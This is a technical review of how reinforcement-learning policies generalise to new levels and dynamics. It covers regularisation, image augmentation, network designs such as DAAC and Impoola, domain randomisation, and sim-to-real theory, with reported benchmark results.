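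Lower sensitivity does not ensure that a policy relies on the right information. In a simple version of Song and colleagues' linear problem, input x₁ equals the correct output s in every level, while x₂ equals s only in the training levels. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 give the correct output in training, but only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 does so in new levels. The L2 penalty is proportional to 1² + 0² = 1 for that solution and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for equal weights, so L2 regularisation favours equal weights. Half of the output then comes from x₂, which no longer equals s in new levels.

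L2 regularisation helps with inputs that play no part in training. If an input is always zero in the training levels, the loss never changes its weight, which stays at its random starting value. The policy then reacts arbitrarily when that input becomes active in a new level. L2 prevents this by shrinking the weight towards zero. But in an image-processing network, the same weights are applied across the whole picture, so the penalty can't remove a reaction to backgrounds while leaving the reaction to obstacles intact. This may be why L2 didn't help with new backgrounds in CoinRun.

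Liu and colleagues also propose that L2 makes policies robust to noise. They trained PPO to control a simulated humanoid, multiplying its observations by a random factor at every step. The noise raised the return of the L2-regularised policy from 8,148 to 9,006, but left the unregularised one at about 3,480. They selected the noise level that gave the best return in the original environment, so the result shows that L2 allowed the policy to benefit from noisy training, but doesn't show how either policy would cope with noise after training.

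The humanoid results fit better with a third idea, that L2 makes the network easier to train. Even without noise, the penalty more than doubled the return, from 3,485 to 8,148, and it reduced the length of the policy's weight vector from 30.7 to 8.7. An entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour, also made the actions much more random but raised the return only to 3,805, so more exploration alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the unregularised policy was weak because PPO's default settings work poorly on this task.

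If L2 helps mainly by making training easier, it should raise both training and test returns. If it helps mainly by preventing memorisation, it should lower the training return a little and raise the test return. Bertran and colleagues found a lower training return but no improvement in test return, while Liu and colleagues found higher training returns but had no test environments. In CoinRun, unregularised policies already complete about 99% of their training levels, so easier training could hardly raise that figure. A task like the humanoid, with several body types held out for testing, would be a better place to look for a benefit from easier training.

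### Weight decay and loss of plasticity

A network may also become harder to train as training goes on, which is called loss of plasticity. This is a particular risk in reinforcement learning because the data change whenever the policy does. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that each round of learning starts from the weights the previous round produced rather than random ones. They prove that, for algorithms that learn from a memory of past episodes, the influence of the newest episode shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k episodes, so the thousandth episode contributes about a thousandth of the learning signal.

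Sample Weight Decay makes the algorithm less likely to learn from older experience. Despite its name, it does not shrink the network's weights, so its good results are not evidence for L2 regularisation.

Two methods closely related to L2 do seem to preserve plasticity. Regenerative regularisation penalises ‖θ − θ₀‖² instead of ‖θ‖², which pulls the weights towards their initial values θ₀ rather than towards zero. Soft shrink-and-perturb repeatedly shrinks the weights slightly and adds a little random noise. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several remedies on CoinRun while the training data changed over time. The three most effective were these two and layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer.

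The study scored policies by their average reward throughout training. A network that stays trainable can learn new levels when it is trained on them, which matters for fine-tuning and for training on a changing set of environments, but it does not necessarily perform better in levels it has never practised.

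## Which other regularisers and network changes help?

In CoinRun, adding randomness to the agent's behaviour during training raised scores on new levels more than L2 regularisation did. In a comparison of several methods on Procgen, giving the policy its own network, which does not have to predict the return, produced the largest gains. Altering the training images also helps, but the best alteration differs from game to game. Newer network designs have brought large improvements in some games and almost none in others, and the results for each design come from the group that proposed it.

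### Random actions, altered images and batch normalisation

Image augmentation alters the training images in ways that should leave the best action unchanged. On CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues used a form of Cutout that covers rectangles of the image with random colours. In other runs, they added batch normalisation after every image-processing layer. During training, batch normalisation rescales features using the average and spread of the current batch, so the features of one image depend slightly on the other images in the batch. This adds noise, which can reduce overfitting. At test time, a running average replaces the batch statistics, which removes the noise. With either method, agents trained on 500 levels scored clearly higher on new levels.

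Cobbe and colleagues also made the agent's behaviour more random. In some runs, each action had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. In others, they increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. Both changes helped about equally, and more than Cutout, batch normalisation, L2 or dropout. Learning was slower, so these runs lasted 512 million steps, twice as long as the L2 runs. As with L2, the paper gives no exact scores, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

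Random actions probably help by pushing the agent off its usual route, into states where a memorised routine is useless. Cobbe and colleagues expected a smaller benefit in games that are already unpredictable. They also cite maze experiments in which sticky actions and random starting points often failed to prevent overfitting.

Combining L2 with augmentation and batch normalisation added little. Combining extra randomness with the other regularisers also had little success, and the researchers could not identify why.

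### How altered images can disrupt PPO

Some alterations change which action is correct. Mirroring a platform game, for example, swaps left and right, so the action stored with the image becomes the wrong one. But even a harmless alteration can cause trouble in PPO, as Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain. If f(s) is the altered version of image s, simply training on altered images changes PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities:

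correct ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

ratio with naive augmentation = π_new(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose a policy gives "jump" a probability of 0.2 on the original image and 0.6 on a greyscale copy. Before any update the old and new policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1, but it is 3. If jumping went well, PPO's limit applies because the action already appears far more probable than before, and the policy learns nothing from that step. If jumping went badly, the limit does not apply and the step counts three times as much as it should. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021), whose experiments included several versions of the remedy below, similarly describes the policy after augmentation as too far from the one that collected the data.

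The remedy is DrAC (data-regularised actor-critic), which computes PPO's objective J_PPO on the original images only. The altered images appear in two penalties, with a coefficient α that sets their strength:

J = J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V)

G_π = KL(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | f(s)))

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalties push the network to give the same action probabilities and the same value for an image and its altered copy.

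Raileanu and colleagues tested DrAC on all 16 Procgen games with the easy protocol and ten runs per game. They expressed each score as a percentage of PPO's score in the same game, so PPO averages 100. Using the best of eight augmentations for each game, DrAC averaged 138.1 on new levels and naive augmentation averaged 131.3. The difference is smaller than either result's standard deviation, but this comparison uses only the best augmentation for each game, which by definition does little harm. With greyscale and random filters in three games, naive augmentation scored far below plain PPO, while DrAC matched or beat PPO. DrAC's penalties seem most useful as protection against a poor choice of augmentation.

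The choice of augmentation matters a great deal. Random crops were best in half of the games and colour changes in several others, with no obvious connection to how a game looks. Ninja and Jumper look similar, but agents did best with different augmentations in each. Using crops in every game averaged 132.7, while picking an augmentation at random for each update averaged 103.4. Raileanu and colleagues therefore automated the choice. Their algorithm scores each augmentation by its recent training return, adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and favours the highest scorer. It averaged 139.7 without requiring anyone to compare the augmentations beforehand.

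Backgrounds that have no effect on the game still influenced the resulting policies' actions, but less than they did with PPO. Replacing the background of a training image changed the policy's action probabilities by a divergence of 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic choice.

### Mixing pairs of images

Cutout and crops alter one image at a time. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, argue that such changes add little variety, and instead blend pairs of images, usually from different levels:

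mixed image = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2

mixed target = λ × target 1 + (1 − λ) × target 2

The targets are the advantages and values that PPO learns from. If λ, the weight on the first image, is 0.9 and the two images have advantages of 2 and −1, the mixed advantage is 1.7. Actions cannot be averaged, so the mixture takes the action of the image with the larger weight. Most values of λ fall close to 0 or 1, so a typical mixture looks like one image with a faint trace of another. Mixing the images but not the targets brought no improvement in some games.

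Wang and colleagues trained on 500 hard-mode levels for 200 million steps, with three runs in each of six games. Their method beat PPO by a wide margin and improved scores more consistently than L2 or batch normalisation. Coloured Cutout, random crops and random filters did worse, and in some games they scored below plain PPO.

This seems to contradict the good results for augmentation in the DrAC study, but Wang and colleagues applied each augmentation to every game without consistency penalties. The details of an augmentation also matter. The published code for random crops cut a 64 × 64 window out of a 64 × 64 image, which left the image unchanged. Wang and colleagues enlarged the image to 75 × 75 before cropping, while Raileanu and colleagues added 12 pixels to each side.

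### Information bottlenecks

An information bottleneck limits how much a network's internal features reveal about the image. An ordinary network turns image s into a fixed list of features z. With a bottleneck, it outputs a probability distribution p(z | s), draws the features from it, and incurs a penalty:

β × KL(p(z | s) ‖ q(z))

Here q(z) is the same distribution for every image, typically a standard normal, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If p(z | s) equalled q(z) for every image, the penalty would be zero, but the features would contain no information about the image and the policy could not react to the screen. Training therefore favours features that keep what is useful for choosing actions and discard the rest.

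Drawing features at random causes problems that don't arise in image classification. The noise can make the agent take a fatal move that ends the episode early. It also makes the value estimates less stable and distorts PPO's ratio when the old and new policies draw different features. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* addresses these problems by switching the noise off while the agent acts and the network estimates values. The policy's update averages a gradient computed with noise and one computed without it.

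The paper tested this combination in a grid world with one to three connected rooms and a new layout in every episode. The agent reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts, whereas the other trained agents reached it in under 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts. In CoinRun, the combination also beat a strong baseline that already used weight decay and altered images. Adding either dropout or batch normalisation to the same baseline lowered its score.

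The benefit did not extend to all of Procgen. When Raileanu and colleagues tested the method on all 16 games, it averaged 102.9% of PPO's score on new levels, but its median was 86.2%, so it did clearly worse than PPO in at least half of the games.

### Separate policy and value networks

Implementations of PPO that learn from images usually use one network to output both the policy and the value function. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) identify a conflict between the two. They compare two levels of Ninja, a platform game in which reaching the goal is worth 10. Both levels start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and the correct move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.99, their starting states are worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

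Nothing relevant on the screen shows how long each level is, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A network can therefore predict the values correctly by linking background colour to level length. If the policy uses the same features, it may depend on the background too, although the colour doesn't affect which action is best.

PPO's predictions fit this account. After training on 200 levels, but not after training on 10,000, the predicted value rose almost in a straight line over a Ninja episode, as if it were calculated from the number of steps remaining. Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO's value error and its score on new levels both increased with the number of training levels. This correlation is weaker evidence, because a larger set of levels is harder to memorise and also gives the policy more to learn from, so the error and the score would rise together even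 if neither affected the other.

Using separate networks for the policy and the value function does not work on its own. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and the policy network normally learns many of its features by predicting values. In earlier experiments on Procgen, agents whose policy network lacked this value training made no visible progress in many games. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (PPG, 2020) avoids this problem by alternating between two phases. In the first, separate networks learn the policy and the value function as in PPO. In the second, the policy network also learns to predict values, while a penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were before.

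PPG still trains the policy network to predict values. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, trains it to predict the advantage instead, and uses a separate network to estimate the values needed to calculate advantages. Because the advantage is a difference between two values, most of the effect of level length cancels out in the two Ninja levels. An extended version, IDAAC, adds another network that is trained to predict which of two moments in an episode came first. The policy network learns features that keep these predictions close to chance, so the features should contain little information about the time remaining.

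Raileanu and Fergus tested two variants of DAAC on four games, which helps isolate the cause of its better results. One variant kept the networks separate but trained the policy network to predict values. The other predicted advantages but used a shared network that also learned values. Both did worse than DAAC on training and new levels, which supports the claim that predicting values harms the policy's features. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages works better.

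### Results under one protocol

Raileanu and coauthors tested all the methods below on the same 16 games under the easy protocol, with ten runs each, so their studies provide the most direct comparison. Scores are again percentages of PPO's score, averaged over games.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random distortion of colours and textures | 87.6 | 78.0 |
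| Information bottleneck with selective noise | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixture regularisation | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| DrAC, automatic choice of augmentation | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC did better on new ones. IDAAC's lead over DAAC is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 6, so its extra network may add nothing. The difference between the two columns is not a generalisation gap, because each column has its own PPO baseline.

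Percentages of PPO's score also exaggerate gains in games where PPO does badly. In BigFish, where scores run from about 1 to 40, a score of 9 where PPO gets 3 counts as 300%, although the policy has moved only from 5% to 21% of the way up that range. The median for DrAC with automatic choice was 118.5, below its average of 139.7, so a few games account for much of the improvement.

Some of these results are more convincing because they come from a group that did not invent the method. Both groups found that mixture regularisation improved on PPO. PPG came close to DAAC here, although it was designed to learn quickly rather than to generalise, and Keshari found no test on held-out levels in its published code. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports that PPG significantly improves generalisation, and attributes this to solving the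 problems of shared networks. The support for DrAC and DAAC in this table is weaker because their designers ran the comparison.

Lee and colleagues' method, which randomly distorts colours and textures, more than doubled success in CoinRun when only the background changed. On new Procgen levels, which also differ in layout, it scored 22% below PPO. Training a policy to ignore colour helps when only colour changes, but can hurt when a game uses colour to distinguish objects, as heist does with its keys and locks.

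### Average pooling

Network design can matter as much as the regulariser. On CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues improved on IMPALA-CNN with a version that has twice as many channels and five residual blocks instead of three. Even larger networks brought diminishing returns.

*Impoola* changes IMPALA-CNN only at the point where its image-processing layers end. For a 64 × 64 image, these layers produce 32 feature maps of 8 × 8 cells. IMPALA-CNN flattens them into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the next layer connects each number to each of its 256 units with a separate weight. That layer contains 84% of the network's 626,256 parameters. The researchers became suspicious of the layer when a programming mistake shrank it to a fraction of its size and the agent still played well.

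Impoola averages each feature map to a single number, leaving 32 numbers instead of 2,048. These averages can indicate that an obstacle is present but contain much less information about its position. In tests on BigFish, shifting the characters on the screen changed Impoola's action probabilities far less than those of the network that flattens the maps.

Trained with PPO on all 16 games under the easy protocol, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters. At equal width, the two networks did almost equally well on the training levels, so most of the improvement in easy mode came from better generalisation. Impoola also did better on both training and new levels in a harder test with 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, and it improved a version of DQN.

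The gains were largest in games where the character moves around a fixed view. When the view follows the character, positions on the screen mean the same thing in every level, and the flattened network can use them. That network did better in coinrun and ninja, particularly early in training, but its advantage faded in the harder test. Averaging each map down to 2 × 2 cells, which keeps rough position information, gave intermediate results in games with a fixed view and matched IMPALA-CNN when the view follows the character.

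### Sparse attention

Masking parts of the image can also discard irrelevant detail, but the network that computes the mask can itself fail on a new level. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, try to make the mask more reliable. Their policy uses attention, which lets the features from each region of the image draw information from those of other regions. A learned switch turns the connection between each pair of regions on or off. In the first layer, each switch depends only on the two regions it connects, so a change elsewhere in the image can't affect it. A penalty pushes the share of open paths through the network towards 5%.

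The agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs in each of ten games. Each cell in the table gives the return on training levels, then on new levels.

| Game | Ordinary network | Attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 6.90 / 2.19 | 5.33 / 3.85 | 13.24 / 10.95 |
| BigFish | 9.73 / 2.35 | 14.42 / 11.32 | 26.51 / 21.61 |
| Leaper | 4.11 / 3.71 | 9.74 / 8.88 | 9.75 / 9.11 |
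| StarPilot | 44.68 / 42.56 | 37.27 / 36.69 | 48.61 / 46.38 |
| CoinRun | 9.78 / 8.92 | 9.68 / 8.42 | 9.51 / 8.84 |
| Maze | 9.26 / 4.69 | 5.78 / 4.88 | 9.77 / 5.41 |

In Dodgeball, sparse attention nearly tripled the return of ordinary attention on new levels. Return on the training levels also more than doubled, so part of the gain came from learning the game better. In Leaper, almost all of the improvement came from attention itself, not from making it sparse. The ordinary network did poorly there because it hardly learned the training levels. In CoinRun, sparse attention did no better than the ordinary network.

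Horsch and colleagues expected sparse attention to help little in Maze, because finding a route requires information from most of the image. An agent with sparse attention scored 9.77 on the training mazes but 5.41 on new ones, barely above the 5 that the Procgen benchmark lists for a policy that cannot see the screen.

Baselines differ too much between papers to rank this method against DAAC or Impoola. The ordinary PPO network scored 42.56 on new StarPilot levels here, but 25.0 in the comparison by Chen and colleagues under the same easy protocol. This gap is more than four times what sparse attention added in this game. Horsch and colleagues also used the same training settings for every network and note that tuning them for each game might narrow the differences.

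### Consistency in agents that plan

All the methods above choose actions directly from the current image. A model-based agent also learns to predict how each action will change its internal features, and it chooses actions by simulating several steps ahead. An unfamiliar background can distort the features of the first image, and the error may then grow with every simulated step. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the initial distortion and the growing error.

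VIGOR extends TD-MPC2, an existing model-based algorithm. It shifts every image in a training batch by a few pixels and overlays half of them with unrelated pictures. One penalty trains the agent's multi-step predictions from either kind of image to match the features of the images that actually followed, which are shifted but not overlaid. Another penalty keeps the features of the two versions of an image close together.

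Agents trained in clean scenes and were then tested on seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds and lighting. The tests covered six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a simulated figure walk, and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, with ten runs each.

| Method | Control Suite, average return | Robosuite, average return |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
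| SRM, the best competing method | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |

VIGOR's 44% lead over SRM on Robosuite depends partly on a few high scores. The lead falls to 16% (58.7 to 50.5) when only the middle half of results is averaged. The same additions raised the average return of DreamerV3, a model-based algorithm with a different design, from 635.3 to 767.8 on the Control Suite and from 64.3 to 98.1 on Robosuite, so the benefit isn't specific to TD-MPC2.

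Strong augmentation without a stable reference did poorly here as well. On two Control Suite tasks, training only on heavily altered images gave 48% of VIGOR's return, while training only on slightly shifted images gave 83%. Removing the penalty on predictions left 89% of the return on those tasks, but only 46% on two Robosuite tasks with more severe visual changes. Other strong alterations worked nearly as well as overlaid pictures, as long as the penalties were kept. Camera rotation remained difficult for VIGOR, and Park and colleagues leave changes in dynamics to future work.

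## Does varying the environment's parameters during training help?

Varying a simulator's physical parameters during training usually helps a policy perform well under new values of those parameters, especially values inside the range it trained on. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the task. In one study of five simulated control tasks, varying the parameters doubled the score under changed dynamics in one task and made no clear difference in another. Methods that try to improve on plain randomisation have had mixed results. There are some theoretical guarantees, but most assume that the simulator can reproduce the real environment.

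### How domain randomisation works

The designer first matches a simulator to the real system as closely as possible, then chooses which parameters to vary. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, made this choice with a sensitivity analysis of their system, a pole hinged to a motorised cart. Each parameter gets a range, often an interval around its estimated value. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy usually isn't told these values. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then trains on the episodes to maximise the average return:

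J_DR(π) = average of J(π, c) over contexts c drawn from the chosen ranges

The objective in domain randomisation is the same as J_train in the definition of the generalisation gap, except that the designer chooses the training contexts. Domain randomisation therefore changes the data but not the learning algorithm.

EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) optimizes the policy for the contexts where it does worst, rather than for the average over all contexts. In Packer and colleagues' implementation, each round consists of 100 episodes, each in a new context. The algorithm trains the policy on all 100 episodes for the first 100 rounds, then only on the 10 with the lowest returns in each round.

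A third approach, RL², trains a policy to infer the context from recent experience. Its recurrent network receives the previous action and reward as well as the current state. The context stays the same for several episodes, and the network's memory carries over from one to the next, so the policy can learn to use information from earlier episodes.

### A cart of unknown mass

A simple example shows how the three approaches differ. Xu and Tran's cart weighs 0.94 kg, but suppose that a policy has to stop a rolling cart that may weigh either 0.5 kg or 1 kg, with equal probability. There is no friction, and the cart's starting speed varies. At each step the policy observes the speed v and pushes against the motion with an impulse of k × v. For a cart of mass m, the new speed is:

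v_next = v(1 − k/m)

With k = 1, the heavier cart stops at once, but the lighter one reverses direction with every push without slowing down. A policy trained only on the heavier cart would therefore never stop the lighter one. The table shows how much of the original speed remains under different policies.

| Policy | 0.5 kg, one push | 1 kg, one push | 0.5 kg, two pushes | 1 kg, two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
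| Trained on 1 kg only (k = 1) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Best average (k = 0.6) | 20% | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Best worst case (k = 0.67) | 33% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| With memory (k = 0.6, then k = m) | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Setting k to 0.6 minimises the average squared speed after one push. Setting it to 0.67 does better with the heavier cart but worse with the lighter one, and the average is slightly worse. Both values are compromises because no fixed k suits both masses.

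A policy with memory can compare the cart's speed before and after the first push, calculate the mass, and stop the cart with the second push. A policy without memory can't tell the carts apart, because either could be moving at any given speed. Memory doesn't improve the first push, so it would be useless if the episode ended there. It also isn't needed when the same response suits every mass. For example, if the aim were to reach the end of the track as fast as possible, full power would be right for both carts.

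### EPOpt and RL² against plain algorithms

Packer and colleagues compared these approaches on their six control tasks, building EPOpt and RL² on top of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic). Like PPO, A2C learns a policy and a value function from fresh experience, but it doesn't limit how far each update can change the policy. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum, holding a single pendulum upright, and making two simulated robots walk (a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper").

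For the walking robots, Packer and colleagues varied motor power, torso density and joint friction. The hopper's default power, for example, is 0.75. The Random version draws it from 0.6 to 0.9, and the Extreme version from 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1.1. In the Extreme version, every parameter is outside its Random range at once. They chose the ranges by hand to make a policy trained on the default parameters struggle in Random and fail in Extreme, so the size of those drops in performance is partly by design.

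Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes and was then scored by how often it succeeded, for example by walking 20 metres, over 1,000 more. Interpolation is the success rate after training and testing on Random. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates: from Deterministic to Random, from Deterministic to Extreme, and from Random to Extreme. The table shows averages over the six tasks. The RL² policies used a recurrent network and the others a simple feed-forward one.

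| Algorithm | Default environment, % | Interpolation, % | Extrapolation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Plain A2C did almost as well when trained and tested across the Random range as when trained and tested on the default parameters. Policies trained only on the default parameters usually did much worse in Random, which is the study's main evidence that randomisation helps. The extrapolation score is less useful for judging the effect of randomisation, because two of its three components come from policies trained without it.

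Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones. EPOpt with PPO was an exception. It had the best interpolation score of all and a better extrapolation score than plain PPO. It did better than PPO in the three tasks where actions are continuous forces (the single pendulum, the half-cheetah and the hopper) and worse in the other three. On the hopper, it nearly doubled PPO's interpolation score of 39.7%.

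EPOpt with A2C and both versions of RL² did poorly even in the default environment, so their low test scores mostly reflect a failure to learn the tasks. The recurrent network was part of the problem for PPO, whose interpolation score fell to 41.0% when it used one. But A2C with a recurrent network still reached 72.2%, so the network alone doesn't explain the 46.3% for RL² with A2C. RL² also had an advantage in the test, because only the second of its two episodes in each environment counted. These results show that RL² was hard to train with 15,000 episodes. They are weak evidence about how useful inferring the context is, since most of the RL² policies never learned to do the task well.

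### Noise and changed dynamics

Zhao and colleagues compared noise with lasting changes in dynamics on five simulated tasks: balancing a single or double pendulum on a cart, and making a hopper, a half-cheetah or a two-legged walker move. For each setting, they trained 12 policies from different random seeds and averaged the results over 20 test episodes per policy.

Some tests added noise at every step to the observations, the actions or the physical parameters. Others drew new physical parameters once per episode. For the walker, these were body mass, friction, gravity and a constant wind. A number σ sets the strength of each kind of variation, and σ = 0 is the default environment. The table shows the walker's test return at σ = 0.2 after PPO training with either no variation or the same kind and strength of variation as in the test.

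| Variation in the test | Trained without it | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| Action noise | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Noise in physical parameters | 3,134 | 3,225 |
| New physical parameters each episode | 3,229 | 2,985 |

Training with action noise greatly improved the return, raising it from 920 to 1,952 even when the test noise was twice as strong as the training noise. Varying the dynamics did not clearly help. The difference of 244 in the last row is well within the variation between policies, and at σ = 0.4 the two returns were almost identical (2,462 and 2,468).

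One likely reason is that there was less to gain, since the policy trained without variation lost only 13% of its return when the dynamics changed, compared with 43% when action noise appeared in the test. Varying the dynamics also made the task harder to learn. It reduced the training return from 3,129 to 2,445 and the test return in the default environment from 3,725 to 3,418, although the second difference is also within the variation between policies.

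The walker was the exception among the five tasks. Each score in the next table combines test returns across changes in dynamics of different sizes. The table also includes two changes to PPO that leave the training environment alone: a smaller network, with 16 units instead of 64 in each hidden layer, and an entropy bonus.

| Task | PPO | Varied dynamics | Smaller network | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
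| Walker | 2,114 | 2,233 | 2,316 | 3,272 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,940 | 1,970 | 1,780 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,871 | 3,748 | 3,035 | 2,678 |
| Single pendulum | 942 | 999 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Double pendulum | 7,014 | 8,174 | 8,032 | 7,437 |

Zhao and colleagues mark the improvement from varied dynamics as statistically significant in every task except the walker. The improvement is convincing for the half-cheetah and the double pendulum. For the hopper and the single pendulum, it is smaller than the standard deviation of plain PPO's scores, so those results are less certain.

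The smaller network, trained without any variation, did about as well as training on varied dynamics in four of the five tasks. Some of the drop under changed dynamics therefore seems to be ordinary overfitting, which a simpler policy can reduce. The entropy bonus raised the average score in all five tasks and was by far the best option for the walker, but it lowered the double pendulum's score from 7,495 to 5,623 when the physical parameters changed at every step.

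Adversarial training perturbs the observations in the direction that most increases the size of the policy's actions. Under changed dynamics, it did worse than plain PPO in four of the five tasks. For the single pendulum, the score fell from 942 to 406.

*GzDRL* (2026) found a clearer benefit from randomisation. It trained two policies to balance an inverted pendulum on a simulated drone. One trained with fixed parameters, while the other trained with the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times changing every 10 episodes, by up to 10% in either direction. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the fixed-parameter policy averaged a reward of 440 and the randomised policy 643. The randomised policy's reward during training was slightly lower (398 compared with 428), so choosing by training reward would have selected the policy that did worse in testing.

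### Training return as a guide to robustness

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern across seven versions of PPO. For each of their five tasks and four kinds of test variation, they correlated the versions' training returns with their test scores over a range of variation strengths. Eighteen of the 20 correlations were negative. The strongest was −0.95, for the half-cheetah with observation noise. Under changed dynamics, the correlation was +0.32 for the double pendulum and between −0.42 and −0.63 for the other four tasks.

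With only seven points, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only three of the 20 correlations are significant, and none of those involves changed dynamics. The consistent sign is still a good reason not to choose a policy by its training return, but it doesn't mean that learning a task better makes a policy less robust in general. In the walker task, training return and robustness rose together at first, and robustness declined only as training continued.

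### What theory guarantees about unseen environments

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analysed when a randomised policy must do well in the real environment. They measured its shortfall:

shortfall = best possible return in the real environment − the policy's return there

They call this the sim-to-real gap. It compares the policy with the best one for the real environment, whereas the term usually means the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and in the real environment.

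Suppose there are M equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real environment exactly. Suppose also that some policy has a shortfall of at most C in every simulator. The randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls over all M simulators add up to at most M × C. No shortfall can be negative, so the one in the real environment can't exceed M × C. With 10 simulators and C = 2, the limit is 20.

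The remaining step is to find a policy with a small C. If any two simulators differ measurably somewhere, a policy with memory can go there, work out which environment it is in and then act optimally. The bound on the shortfall then grows only with powers of the logarithm of the episode length H. If some simulators are too similar to tell apart, the bound is:

shortfall ≤ constant × D√(M³H log(MH))

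This loss grows roughly with the square root of the episode length H, so the average loss per step approaches zero in long episodes. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the result depends on the policy having memory. Without memory, a policy can't identify its environment, and in the worst case it loses return at a constant rate however long the episode lasts.

D in the bound is an upper limit on the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other by the best route. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. A walking robot that can't get up after a fall violates this assumption, and Chen and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail completely. They also assume that training finds the best possible policy with memory, whereas the RL² results show that training such policies can be difficult in practice.

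When parameters vary continuously, there are infinitely many simulators, and the chance of drawing one that exactly matches the real environment is zero. The bound then grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real environment. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that p shrinks exponentially as the number of parameters grows. For example, if "close" means within a tenth of each parameter's range, p is 0.1 for one parameter, 0.001 for three and one in a million for six. The theory therefore guarantees little when six parameters are randomised, though doing so may still work, because the bound describes the worst case.

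### Linear systems

Sharper results exist for a simpler kind of control problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state x and the action u, plus noise:

x_next = Ax + Bu + noise

The controller is a fixed rule without memory, u = Kx. Its cost is a weighted sum of the squared state and the squared action, so the aim is to keep the state near zero without large actions.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied control when A and B have to be estimated from N experiments. In one example, the state is a single number and the true system is x_next = 1.05x + u + noise, but the 1.05 is estimated as 1.01. The example penalises control effort heavily, so the best controller for the estimated system makes only small corrections, u = −0.0424x. In the true system, the state then grows by about 0.8%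 per step and doubles roughly every 90 steps. A controller designed for a range of values that included 1.05 would have stabilised the true system.

Fujinami and colleagues compared three ways to design a controller from such data. The first treats the estimate as exact. The second, robust control, minimises the worst-case cost over all systems that fit the data reasonably well. The third, domain randomisation, minimises the average cost over the same set. The researchers proved that, with enough data, the excess cost of domain randomisation falls at the best rate any method can achieve. Their bound for robust control also falls as 1/N, but with a larger constant.

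In simulations of a system with three state variables, randomisation and robust control both needed fewer experiments than the first method to keep the system stable. As data accumulated, randomisation overtook robust control and matched the first method. The theory doesn't yet explain randomisation's advantage with little data.

In these problems, the average objective is stricter than it was for the cart. If a controller leaves even a small share of the sampled systems unstable, its average cost is infinite, so the best average controller can't leave a few systems unstable to do better on the rest.

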